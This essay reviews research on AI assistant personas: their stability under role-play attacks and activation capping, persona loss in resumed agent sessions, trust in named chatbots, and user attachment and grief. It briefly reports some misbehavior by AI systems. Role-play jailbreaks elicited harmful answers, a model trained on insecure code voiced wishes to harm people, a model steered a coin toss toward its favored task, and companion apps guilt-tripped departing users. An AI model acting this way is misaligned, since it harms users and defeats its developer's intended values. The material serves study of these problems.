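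The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their collected answers, which was close to the default assistant's average. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama identified the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

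Capping doesn't necessarily remove an assigned persona. The capped Qwen still accepted the role of a criminal, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. This is roughly the compromise view, in which the assistant plays a character but keeps the developer's values. Capping cut successful attacks by nearly 60%, which still leaves many. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time or used extended reasoning, and the users in the long conversations were simulated. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, so a bank that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to do it.

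A cap that suits one language may not suit another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. They compared the resulting axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two English runs scored 0.969 against each other. The Spanish axis scored 0.911 against the English one, and the Swahili axis only 0.378. Random variation probably doesn't explain the Swahili result, because two Swahili runs scored 0.886 against each other.

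In general, the less common a language was on the web, the further the model's ordinary answers in it were from the English default. A cap set for English would have altered ordinary answers in all 30 other languages. Yoo and colleagues translated their prompts by machine and didn't have people check them, so some of the differences may come from the translations. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that the Maya it tested in English has the same default character in Swahili, or is as steady.

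### When the software drops the persona

A persona can also disappear because the software stops supplying it when a session resumes. In October 2026, Fraile Navarro reported that this had happened to the personal agent named Paul. The agent had begun treating Paul as somebody else after a series of heartbeats, regular automated messages that told it to check for tasks, so Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetition was the cause. But when the software supplied the persona at every turn, the agent passed all 46 tests, including an exact replay of the original conversation.

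In the main experiment, Fraile Navarro ran sessions with 1 to 15 heartbeats and then sent an ordinary human message. None of 20 sessions failed when the persona was supplied again at each turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it wasn't. In the failed sessions, the agent spoke of Paul as someone else, didn't recognize that the user was writing to it, or sent only the automatic acknowledgment meant for a heartbeat. More heartbeats didn't make failure more likely.

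The conversation history, which the software did keep, could sometimes sustain the persona by itself. After a human exchange with plenty of detail about Paul, none of 20 sessions treated Paul as someone else, even without the persona in the system prompt. When a single heartbeat replaced that exchange, all 10 sessions failed in some way. Heartbeats are automated and contain almost nothing about Paul, and the experiment couldn't show which of these caused the failures. Restoring the persona fixed the problem in all 10 sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

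Ordinary conversation could hide the fault. When the user replied that the agent's messages were plainly getting through, the agent went back to chatting normally in 13 of 37 affected sessions. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had recovered this way who the user was talking to. Only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had received the persona throughout. Most of the others identified themselves as Claude, the model's default identity. The scoring rules changed after coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names, but the original rules gave a similar result, with 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

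In another test, the user's message didn't mention Paul. All 10 agents without the persona replied with no visible confusion, then identified themselves as Claude when asked. The fault was therefore present even when the user didn't use the name, and using it had only made the fault visible.

These experiments cover one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and one software setup, so the failure rates may not apply elsewhere. The software's makers have since changed it to supply the persona at every turn. But a similar fault could be serious at a bank. A customer who resumed yesterday's chat might get a polite, sensible reply from an assistant that no longer had Maya's instructions never to guess at a balance and to offer a human colleague. The transcript might look normal, so to catch the fault the bank would have to record what its software sends to the model at each turn, as well as what the customer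 sees.

### Why models return to the default

Paul and the fictional characters in *Persistent Personas?* both gave way to the model's trained default. One explanation is the persona selection model, in which Marks and colleagues propose that post-training selects and refines one character from the many a model has learned. On their account, the model keeps producing what the most likely character would write next. Training makes the default assistant very likely, and a system prompt makes Maya more likely. If the prompt disappears or loses influence, the default becomes the most likely character again.

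The same account can explain why the model sometimes departs from its default persona. The conversation is also evidence about who is speaking, and an intimate late-night exchange resembles texts in which the other speaker is a close friend or a mystic rather than a consultant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a related argument by the blogger nostalgebraist, who sees the assistant as a fictional character that its developers never fully specified, so the model has to fill the gaps with whatever it learned elsewhere.

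Marks and colleagues find support in the Assistant Axis, which also exists in models that have had only pre-training, where it separates helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, from spiritual ones. This suggests the assistant doesn't come entirely from post-training. They also point to experiments in which developers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began expressing a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. They argue that sabotaging someone's code suggests a malicious character, while supplying insecure code on request suggests an obedient one.

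If they are right, a bank that trains its own Maya has to consider what each reply implies about Maya's character. If the bank wants to keep its fraud checks secret, training Maya to answer "I don't know how those work" would teach it to lie, and might make it more willing to lie about fees. The bank could instead train it to say "I can't discuss those", which is true and still keeps the checks secret.

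There is also evidence that the assistant's character affects more than its own replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would choose between a task the model favored and a harmful one. The model completed the user's sentence with the result that led to the favored task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The version with only pre-training typically chose the two results about equally often. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles how complete their account is. They also say that training a model to keep users engaged might teach it to switch characters to hold each user's interest. Such an assistant could be inconsistent even if each character was stable.

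### Staying near the default

How a developer gives a model its persona affects how easily a user can dislodge it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 characters, such as a sarcastic one and a caring one, into three small models. They compared these with the same characters produced by system prompts or by steering, which means altering activations directly. They told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. The prompted characters often collapsed into a generic helpful assistant, while the trained ones held up best on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a plain tone and the trained model wrote the next, which usually showed the trained character.

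Training is therefore the best protection against a user who tries to push an assistant out of character, at least in small models. It doesn't guarantee good behavior, since one of the 11 characters was a saboteur that gave deliberately bad advice. Training a separate Maya for every customer would be impractical, so the bank will probably have to rely on the developer's training for Maya's values and on a prompt for its name and manner. This suits the compromise view fairly well, because losing the name or manner would hurt the bank less than losing the values.

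The evidence also supports choosing a persona close to the trained default. Such a persona will change less if the prompt loses its influence, and it starts further from the region where harmful answers become more common. A session-bound "Billing assistant" is closest to the default, though frightened customers could still move it away. A sober Maya is probably close too. In *The Assistant Axis*, the models usually took on professional roles such as lawyer and researcher while still describing themselves as AI.

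But how close a persona is to the model's default doesn't depend on whether every user gets the same one. Suppose the bank gives every customer a Maya with a sharp tongue and a colorful past. The bank has then moved its whole service away from the default. Sarcastic and flippant were among the traits least like Llama's default, and pirate was among the roles least like Qwen's. A customer who renames the ordinary assistant Gus and asks for short answers has probably moved it much less, so by this measure Gus could be steadier than Maya.

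The default also changes when a bank replaces its model, and customers attached to the old Maya may notice. Even with the same prompt, the bank would have to repeat its tests, including those of long chats, resumed sessions and conversations with upset customers, before giving the new model the old name.

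## Whether a stable, named persona earns justified trust

If a bank replaces the model behind its assistant, Maya, but keeps the name, customers will probably go on trusting Maya. Whether they should depends on how accurate the new model is, which they can't tell from the name. Most of the relevant experiments measure how much people trust an assistant, or only how much they like it, rather than whether their trust is justified. They therefore don't test the claim by supporters of a lasting persona that it earns justified trust over time.

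### Higher trust and more accurate trust

Trust is justified when people rely on an assistant about as much as its reliability warrants. Suppose an assistant named Maya answers 80% of questions about fees correctly. If customers act on 60% of its answers without checking them, and a friendlier name raises that to 80%, their reliance now matches Maya's reliability. If they already act on 80% and the name raises that to 95%, they now rely on Maya too much. A survey would show higher trust in both cases.

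Matching the averages isn't enough either. Customers who act on 80% of Maya's answers might choose them at random, and would then act on 80% of the wrong ones. They need to act on the right answers and check the wrong ones. A simple measure of how well they do this is:

discernment = share of right answers acted on − share of wrong answers acted on

The score ranges from 0 for customers who can't tell right answers from wrong ones to 100 percentage points for customers who always can. To calculate it, a researcher has to know which answers were right and what customers did with each one.

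*Robot Embodiment & Re-Embodiment*, by Zimmerman, Steinfeld and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an experiment that shows how this might work. In a simulated escape room, 48 people received clues from a robot, a tablet or a voice. Some people got five helpful clues and two unhelpful ones, while others got two helpful and five unhelpful. Participants were less willing to take suggestions from the robot than from the tablet or the voice, yet they thought the voice made more mistakes than the robot. With about eight people in each version, the experiment can't settle much, and it varied the agent's body instead of its name. But a bank could test Maya's name in the same way, by controlling how often the assistant is wrong and recording whether people follow its advice.

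### What a human name and manner change

Araujo (2018), in *Living up to the chatbot hype*, asked 175 people to change the delivery address on an imaginary flower order by chatting with a working chatbot. Some typed "hello" to begin a chat with Emma, which wrote informally. Others typed "start" to begin a chat with ChatBotX, which wrote in stiff, computer-like language. Neither chatbot had a picture.

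People found Emma more human-like. They also felt a stronger emotional connection with the shop, agreeing about half a point more on a seven-point scale that the company cared about them and understood them. But neither their satisfaction nor their general attitude to the company was significantly better. The result for emotional connection also needs some caution, because its standard error is less than a quarter of the one for satisfaction, which is odd when the same people rated both on seven-point scales.

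Araujo didn't measure trust. A customer who feels that her bank cares about her may be more willing to believe its assistant, or she may just enjoy the chat more. The task was easy, and 91% of participants succeeded, so few had reason to doubt the chatbot. Araujo changed the chatbot's name and language together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name.

### Expectations the chatbot can't meet

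A human name can also make customers expect too much. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) first examines 461,689 chats between a phone company's customers and its chatbot in 2016 and 2017. The chatbot had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Since every customer met the same character, the researchers counted how often people used its name, as a rough sign of treating it like a person. Customers who wrote angrily and used the name more gave lower satisfaction ratings, but there was no such link among customers who showed no anger.

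Customers rated only 7.5% of the chats, and some may have become angry because the chatbot was failing them. The researchers adjusted statistically for both weaknesses in the data, then ran four experiments in which they controlled the chatbot's identity. Participants imagined a problem with a camera and then chatted with either "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant" or "the Automated Customer Service Center".

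In an experiment with 197 people, some read a story designed to make them angry, with a late delivery and a long wait on hold. These readers gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the automated center 2.58. People who read a calmer version rated the two about equally. In a similar study with a sad story, people gave Jamie 2.53 stars and the automated center 1.90. So a bank can't assume that upset customers will all react to Maya the same way.

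A later experiment comes closer to measuring whether trust is justified. Before the chat, 171 people rated how much they expected the chatbot to do for them, such as taking action and being proactive. Expectations averaged 5.50 out of 7 for Jamie and 4.94 for the automated center. Both then followed the same script, and afterward people rated what the chatbots had done about equally, at 3.88 and 4.09. Jamie fell short of expectations by 1.62 points and the automated center by 0.85. The human-like cues made expectations less accurate because they raised them without improving the service.

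People in the angry condition were also less willing to buy the camera after chatting with Jamie. Crolic and colleagues think disappointment explains this, but their evidence for that explanation is weaker, because the test of whether expectations affected angry people differently from calm ones wasn't statistically significant.

These experiments didn't measure reliance, since nobody had to decide whether an answer was true. Participants reacted to invented stories and mostly chose from menus, which is very different from conversing with a language model. Jamie also had a portrait and said "I". When the researchers removed the portrait, angry participants' opinion of the company averaged 4.69 out of 7, compared with 5.06 after the automated center and 4.28 after Jamie with the portrait. The 4.69 average didn't differ significantly from either of the others. A name and a first-person manner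 may therefore do little harm without a face, or the study may have been too small to detect the harm.

The harm also disappeared when the chatbot clearly solved the problem. Angry people then thought equally well of the company whichever version they had met. In the last experiment, a warning not to "get your hopes too high" brought expectations of Jamie down to the level of the automated center, and the harm from the human-like cues faded. But the warning lowered expectations of the automated center too. Maya could give such a warning at the start of a chat, but a bank that warned customers about everything Maya said might teach them to doubt correct answers as well as mistakes.

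### A larger test with a language model

Modern assistants converse much better than Emma or Jamie did, so the older results may not apply to them. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz et al., 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The study varied the assistant's presentation and sociability. In presentation, the assistant had either a local version of the name Alex, a human emoji, informal language and replies of varying speed and length, or a robot emoji and steady, neutral replies. In sociability, it was either warm and empathetic, with friendly follow-up questions, or factual.

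After the chat, participants played a trust game in which they could give the AI up to 100 points in the hope of a good return, with real rewards at stake. Those who had chatted with the most human-like version gave almost exactly as many points as those who had chatted with the least human-like one. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. People did send more messages to the human-like version, by 0.25 standard deviations, so a bank that judged Maya by the length of its chats could mistake longer chats for greater trust.

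Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed level because the human-like features didn't make the AI seem more competent or intelligent. This should somewhat reassure people who fear that a name and a warm manner will automatically make customers credulous. However, the most human-like version scored only 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, so a stronger persona, or one with a voice, might have more effect. People also chatted for only a few minutes about everyday subjects such as food, and the researchers caution that financial advice could be different.

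Some countries also differed from the average. Brazilians who used a human-like version reported more trust in it. In Japan, people reported less trust in the version with a human presentation but a factual manner, which is fairly close to a sober bank assistant called Maya. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so these national differences need further research before they can be considered reliable.

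Even a clear rise in trust wouldn't have shown that the trust was justified. Points in a trust game show whether people expect the AI to treat them fairly, but a customer asking about an overdraft needs to know whether the answer is correct. The study didn't vary the chatbot's accuracy or record whether people followed its mistakes. Ratings don't resolve this either, since Eder and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to a model that shared their opinion.

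### One identity in several places

A customer who uses Maya for years will meet it in the app, on the phone and perhaps on a screen in a branch. In *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment*, the Carnegie Mellon team (Luria, Reig and colleagues, 2019) studied a more dramatic version of this, in which one agent moves between robots and other devices. According to the team's summary, 18 participants acted out visiting a driver's license office, checking on work from home, going to a hospital appointment and riding in a self-driving car. Some of the agents they met stayed in one body, while others moved between bodies or shared one.

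Participants were comfortable with an agent that moved between bodies, and found the service more seamless as a result. They liked it less when a task needed expertise, and they struggled to make sense of two agents in one body. Some worried that a future with a single agent for everything would be boring.

In 2020, Reig and colleagues used their three robot designs to study what happens when a robot personalizes its service in front of other people. In the study, 24 pairs of people who already knew each other visited a mock clinic, shop and hotel, and met a different kind of agent in each. The robot had a cardboard body and an iPad for a head, and a researcher secretly controlled its movements and speech.

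Of the 48 participants, 22 said the most comfortable design was the "life agent", which belongs to the customer and follows them from place to place. Another 13 chose one agent for everybody, and five chose a personal agent assigned by the company, which some found redundant. The rest named two designs or had no preference. These answers only partly support Gus over Maya. The company's personal agents were separate characters, but customers hadn't shaped them, and participants who liked the life agent often said they would want to choose its personality.

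Comfort and trust didn't go together, either. Participants rated the life agent lower on trust than the single shared one, though the questionnaire results were fairly uniform. In interviews, people worried that an agent that did everything would be good at nothing. Nine raised doubts about expertise after the clinic, compared with six after the shop and two after the hotel. One would have trusted a life agent with a routine health problem but wanted a second opinion on "a bunch of mystery ailments". It is encouraging that these people adjusted their trust to the difficulty of the task, but nobody checked whether their adjustments were accurate.

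Much of the unease concerned privacy. At the clinic, a life agent mentioned a package that had arrived at the participant's home, and some people found this awkward in front of a companion. Others feared that two agents in one robot would mix up their information. If Maya moves from a customer's phone to a screen in the branch, it should therefore wait for permission before mentioning a balance aloud. When the company's agents spoke in unison, 20 people were uncomfortable, with one calling it "creepy and horrible", and 22 accepted it.

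Participants also wanted confirmation that the robot had heard them correctly and done what it claimed, especially when a mistake would matter. They cared about this more than about human-like behavior. For a bank, the equivalent is a message such as "Payment canceled, reference 4471", with a link to the transaction. Unlike a familiar name, this lets the customer check that the payment was canceled.

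*Human-Robot Collaboration with Distributed and Embodied Intelligence* (Zimmerman and Steinfeld, 2021) summarizes eight of the team's studies. People disliked it when robots recognized them in situations where a human worker wouldn't have, though they minded less if recognition brought them better service. They also wanted to know whom an agent worked for before it used their personal information. A shared Maya can answer that easily. But a customer who has named an assistant Gus and chosen its voice may start to think of it as theirs, even though it works for the bank.

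### Who should take over after a failure

Companies often respond to a failure by passing the customer to somebody else. In *Flailing, Hailing, Prevailing* (2021), Reig, Carter and colleagues compared four ways for a group of robots to recover when one fails. The failing robot could fix its own error and continue, transfer its intelligence to another body, or call a second robot to replace it. In the fourth strategy, the second robot noticed the problem and stepped in uninvited.

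People trusted the system more, and thought it more competent, when the original agent recovered by itself than when another agent took over. This held even if the original agent had to change bodies. By analogy, if a bank's assistant, Maya, quotes the wrong fee, the bank should perhaps let Maya correct it rather than introduce a new character called Tom.

But higher trust after a correction is good for customers only if the repair worked. If Maya corrects one fee and still gets the next one wrong, customers would be mistaken to trust Maya more. Introducing Tom could also mislead people if Tom runs on the same faulty model, because customers who had learned to be careful with Maya might not be as careful with Tom. After a serious error, the bank could state what went wrong and what it changed, and offer a human colleague who can check the account.

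The same study found that people perceived two robots as more alike when both used the same social intelligence. People may therefore judge a new machine partly by what they know of a familiar identity, which is useful if the two machines are equally reliable.

### Trust that carries over from one subject to another

Because the persona is familiar, a customer who trusts Maya for balance inquiries may also trust it for investment advice, where it is less reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that Maya answers 99% of balance questions correctly but only 70% of investment questions. One customer has checked her balance every week for a year and never had a wrong answer. When she asks whether to move her savings into a fund, the reply appears in the same window, under the same name and in the same calm tone. Her experience is good evidence that Maya reports balances correctly, but it gives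 her almost no reason to trust the answer about the fund.

If customers act on 95% of Maya's answers about both balances and investments, acting on the balance answers does them little harm. But 300 of every 1,000 investment answers are wrong, and customers act on 285 of those.

The bank could easily miss this problem, because it appears only when the bank looks at each subject separately. If Maya answers 9,000 balance questions and 1,000 investment questions in a month, its overall accuracy is 96.1%. Customers act on 95% of its answers, so their trust looks almost perfectly justified.

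Making customers more suspicious of everything Maya says about investments would help only partly. The table compares that approach with one in which Maya marks 400 of the 1,000 answers as doubtful, and 240 of those 400 are wrong.

| What customers do | Right answers acted on, of 700 | Wrong answers acted on, of 300 | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on 95% of answers, as with balances | 665 | 285 | 0 points |
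| Act on 50% of answers, chosen at random | 350 | 150 | 0 points |
| Check every answer marked doubtful and act on 95% of the rest | 513 | 57 | 54 points |

General suspicion prevents many losses, but it also leads customers to ignore half of the good advice, and it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. Marking particular answers as doubtful helps much more, if Maya's doubts are reasonably accurate and customers heed them. This is another reason to keep expressions of doubt out of the settings for manner. A customer who turned them off to get shorter replies would move from the last row of the table toward the first.

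Experience with a stable persona won't necessarily correct the problem. Customers can catch a wrong balance on their next statement, but bad investment advice can look good for years, and a loss may have nothing to do with Maya. Customers would therefore keep seeing evidence that Maya is reliable, nearly all of it from questions about balances. The argument from predictability depends on people learning an assistant's habits by using it, which they do only where they find out about its mistakes.

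Customers might not carry their trust over so completely. The participants who doubted a life agent's medical expertise did not, and Zimmerman and Steinfeld report that people objected to an agent that went from airline check-in to co-pilot. But those changes of role were obvious. In a chat, a customer can go from her balance to her savings rate to a choice of funds in three messages, with no sign that she has left the subject Maya is good at.

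A bank could mark the boundary by giving investment questions to an assistant with a different name. Zimmerman and Steinfeld concluded that roles needing great expertise should always have a dedicated robot. A label such as "Billing assistant" already marks part of the boundary, because it suggests that the assistant is for bills. But a new name can make matters worse if "Investment specialist" runs on the same model and is still right only 70% of the time, because the title implies expertise the assistant lacks. At that level of accuracy, the bank would do better to have Maya explain the general terms and pass the decision to a qualified adviser.

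### The comparison a bank would need

None of the experiments described here compares how accurately people rely on a shared, a user-shaped and a session-bound identity over several weeks. The 2020 robot study used the most similar set of identities, but each session lasted about 90 minutes, every agent recognized its customers, and the results came mostly from interviews. The escape room experiment varied how often the advice was good but not who seemed to be giving it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested far more participants, but in only one conversation each.

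A bank could run the missing experiment with volunteers and play money, since it shouldn't give real customers bad advice as a test. For six weeks, one group would use Maya, another would name and adjust their own assistant, and a third would use an unnamed assistant that started afresh each time. All three would get answers with the same content and the same planted mistakes. A fourth group, with an unnamed assistant that remembered them, would help separate the effect of the name from the effect of memory.

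Most of the early questions would concern balances and fees, where the assistant was nearly always right. In the last two weeks, more would concern investments, where it was often wrong. The researchers would record which answers people acted on and which they checked, and calculate discernment separately for each subject. If the Maya group followed more of the bad investment advice than the others, the name would have led them to trust the assistant on a subject where it was unreliable. If they were quicker to notice the change and start checking, a stable persona would have helped them learn when to rely on the assistant.

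## Attachment to a persona and the effects of changing it

Customers who use Maya for years may grow fond of it as well as rely on it. If the bank then changes or withdraws the persona, some of them may feel they have lost someone. This raises the factual question of whether a persona causes attachment by persisting, and the ethical question of what a provider owes people once they are attached. A company might owe its users care in how it ends a persona even if the persona's persistence had little to do with their attachment.

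The best-documented losses come from Replika, an app that sells AI companions, and from ChatGPT.

### Replika's companions in 2023

Replika gives each user a companion whose appearance and personality they can customize. About half of users have a romantic relationship with theirs. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning users. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

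De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Using software that classifies emotion in text, they found that negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 after the update, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The balance didn't shift this way around the same date in 2022, or after a different Replika update. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts the software had labeled sad, and judged that 65 clearly expressed sadness and that 40 attributed it to losing the companion altogether.

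Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, which was still under 1% of the total. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Upset users are probably more likely to post, so we can't infer from these counts what share of all users grieved.

In a survey by the same researchers, 101 Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer and more satisfying than the one with a close friend, though less so than the one with a close family member. In another of their surveys, 120 users rated how much they would mourn different losses, out of 100. The average was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favorite app as by losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more. Both surveys recruited volunteers from Replika's online communities, so the respondents are likely to be unusually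 devoted.

To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. In some versions the companion stayed the same, and in others it turned cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Some people also read that they could restore the original. Their average mourning scores, out of 100, were:

| Imagined update | No option to restore | Option to restore |
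|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option helped people whose companion had changed, but they still mourned more than people whose companion hadn't. It also slightly worried the people whose companion hadn't changed, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change.

Users can feel a sense of loss even when a companion improves. In a further experiment with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 when it could talk to thousands more people and was in love with over 600 of them. De Freitas and colleagues attribute these results to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the original companion has gone. The experiments support that explanation, though imagined losses may differ from real ones.

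### The replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

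After GPT-4o returned to service, users who chose it could still see the assistant's behavior change. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some users needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It also said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and ChatGPT's settings for tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

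OpenAI also promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when". OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1, one of the replacements, left ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o did, so anyone who had moved to it had to move again.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were building their own versions of GPT-4o before its retirement. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers but withdrew the latest version on February 17. The newest remaining version dated from November 2024, so a rebuilt companion might not have behaved quite like the one its user remembered.

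*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief rather than a rational judgment about lost capabilities. Two studies of the posts give a more mixed picture. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One creative professional called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

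Lai also linked users' reactions to the way OpenAI made the change. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. This is only an association, and the posts came from just 381 accounts.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to sort 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to its removal. Of these, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count toward two reasons. These users were attached to GPT-4o, but many also thought they were losing a better product and that OpenAI had treated them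 unfairly.

### Whether persistence causes attachment

Replika's companions and GPT-4o persisted for months or years, but they were also warm, attentive and available at any hour. Any of these traits could have caused the attachment. To isolate the effect of persistence, researchers would have to give some people the same character every day and others a different but equally warm one each day. None of the main trials did this.

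*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but participants also socialized a little less. Every group used a chatbot, so something other than the chatbot, such as the season, could explain both changes. For a given amount of daily use, people who talked to either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended conversations did.

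In a month-long trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The trial varied the chatbot's voice and the subject of conversation, but each participant used the same version of ChatGPT throughout.

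Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing persistence. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship by altering its activations:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

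Here v is a direction that the researchers trained to make replies more relationship-seeking, and λ sets its strength. The model was cold and formal at λ = −1, while at λ = 1 it was warm, talked about itself and sometimes claimed to have had human experiences. The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations.

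On a 100-point scale, people who used the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended than people who used the relationship-avoiding ones. They also felt 10 points better understood and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They found the model 11 points more engaging than the other group did in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health, which included loneliness.

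Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about people who grew sadder at the end of each week while liking the model less, a pattern they saw in 23% of participants. Relationship-seeking produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional matters. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5). The median model released in 2025 behaved like the test model at about λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants may already be fairly close to the peak.

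Memory mattered much less. Participants noticed it, scoring the model 84 out of 100 for remembering them when it had memory and 33 when it didn't. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable they found the model, or on their health. It did move them 3 points toward seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool. The stored summaries included anything the model had said about its own identity, so memory preserved part of the persona as well as facts about the user. The weak effect of memory is some evidence against persistence as the main cause of attachment, but it isn't decisive, because the model had the same manner every day even without memory.

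A Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had a similar result. In the trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. One group's model had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user. Users' closeness to the model depended more on repeated contact than on personalization, though personalization affected how they shared information and sought advice.

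Some evidence points the other way. In *Not Forgotten* (2026), 43 people compared two versions of a humanoid robot head and rated the one with memory warmer and more trustworthy. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which is about teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, warns that a stable personality and a shared history can both deepen attachment. That may be true of some users, but experiments so far link attachment much more clearly to warm, relationship-seeking behavior than to memory, and they have not tested the effect of a lasting name and character.

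### The benefits of attachment

Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, and people who have few others to talk to may gain a good deal from it. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which Replika users reported less loneliness, greater well-being and fewer suicidal thoughts. They also cite experimental evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, which they later attributed to people feeling heard. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a user of Character.AI, where people create and chat with characters, said the chatbot "got me through a really dark time".

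Longer studies are less encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people chatted with a companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. But the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive.

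*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. The researchers adjusted for the many users who dropped out, but an observational study can't rule out other causes.

So a companion could plausibly relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over months. That relief still has value, especially if the user would have spent the evening alone. But the user is worse off overall if the companion replaces people they would otherwise have seen.

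### Apps that discourage people from leaving

A company can also exploit attachment. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps responded to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

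Some replies, such as "You're leaving already?", appealed to guilt. Others appealed to curiosity, for example by mentioning a selfie the user might like to see. A few described physically holding the user back. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults at the end of a 15-minute chat. People who got an ordinary goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Those who were told that the chatbot existed only for them stayed for 42 seconds.

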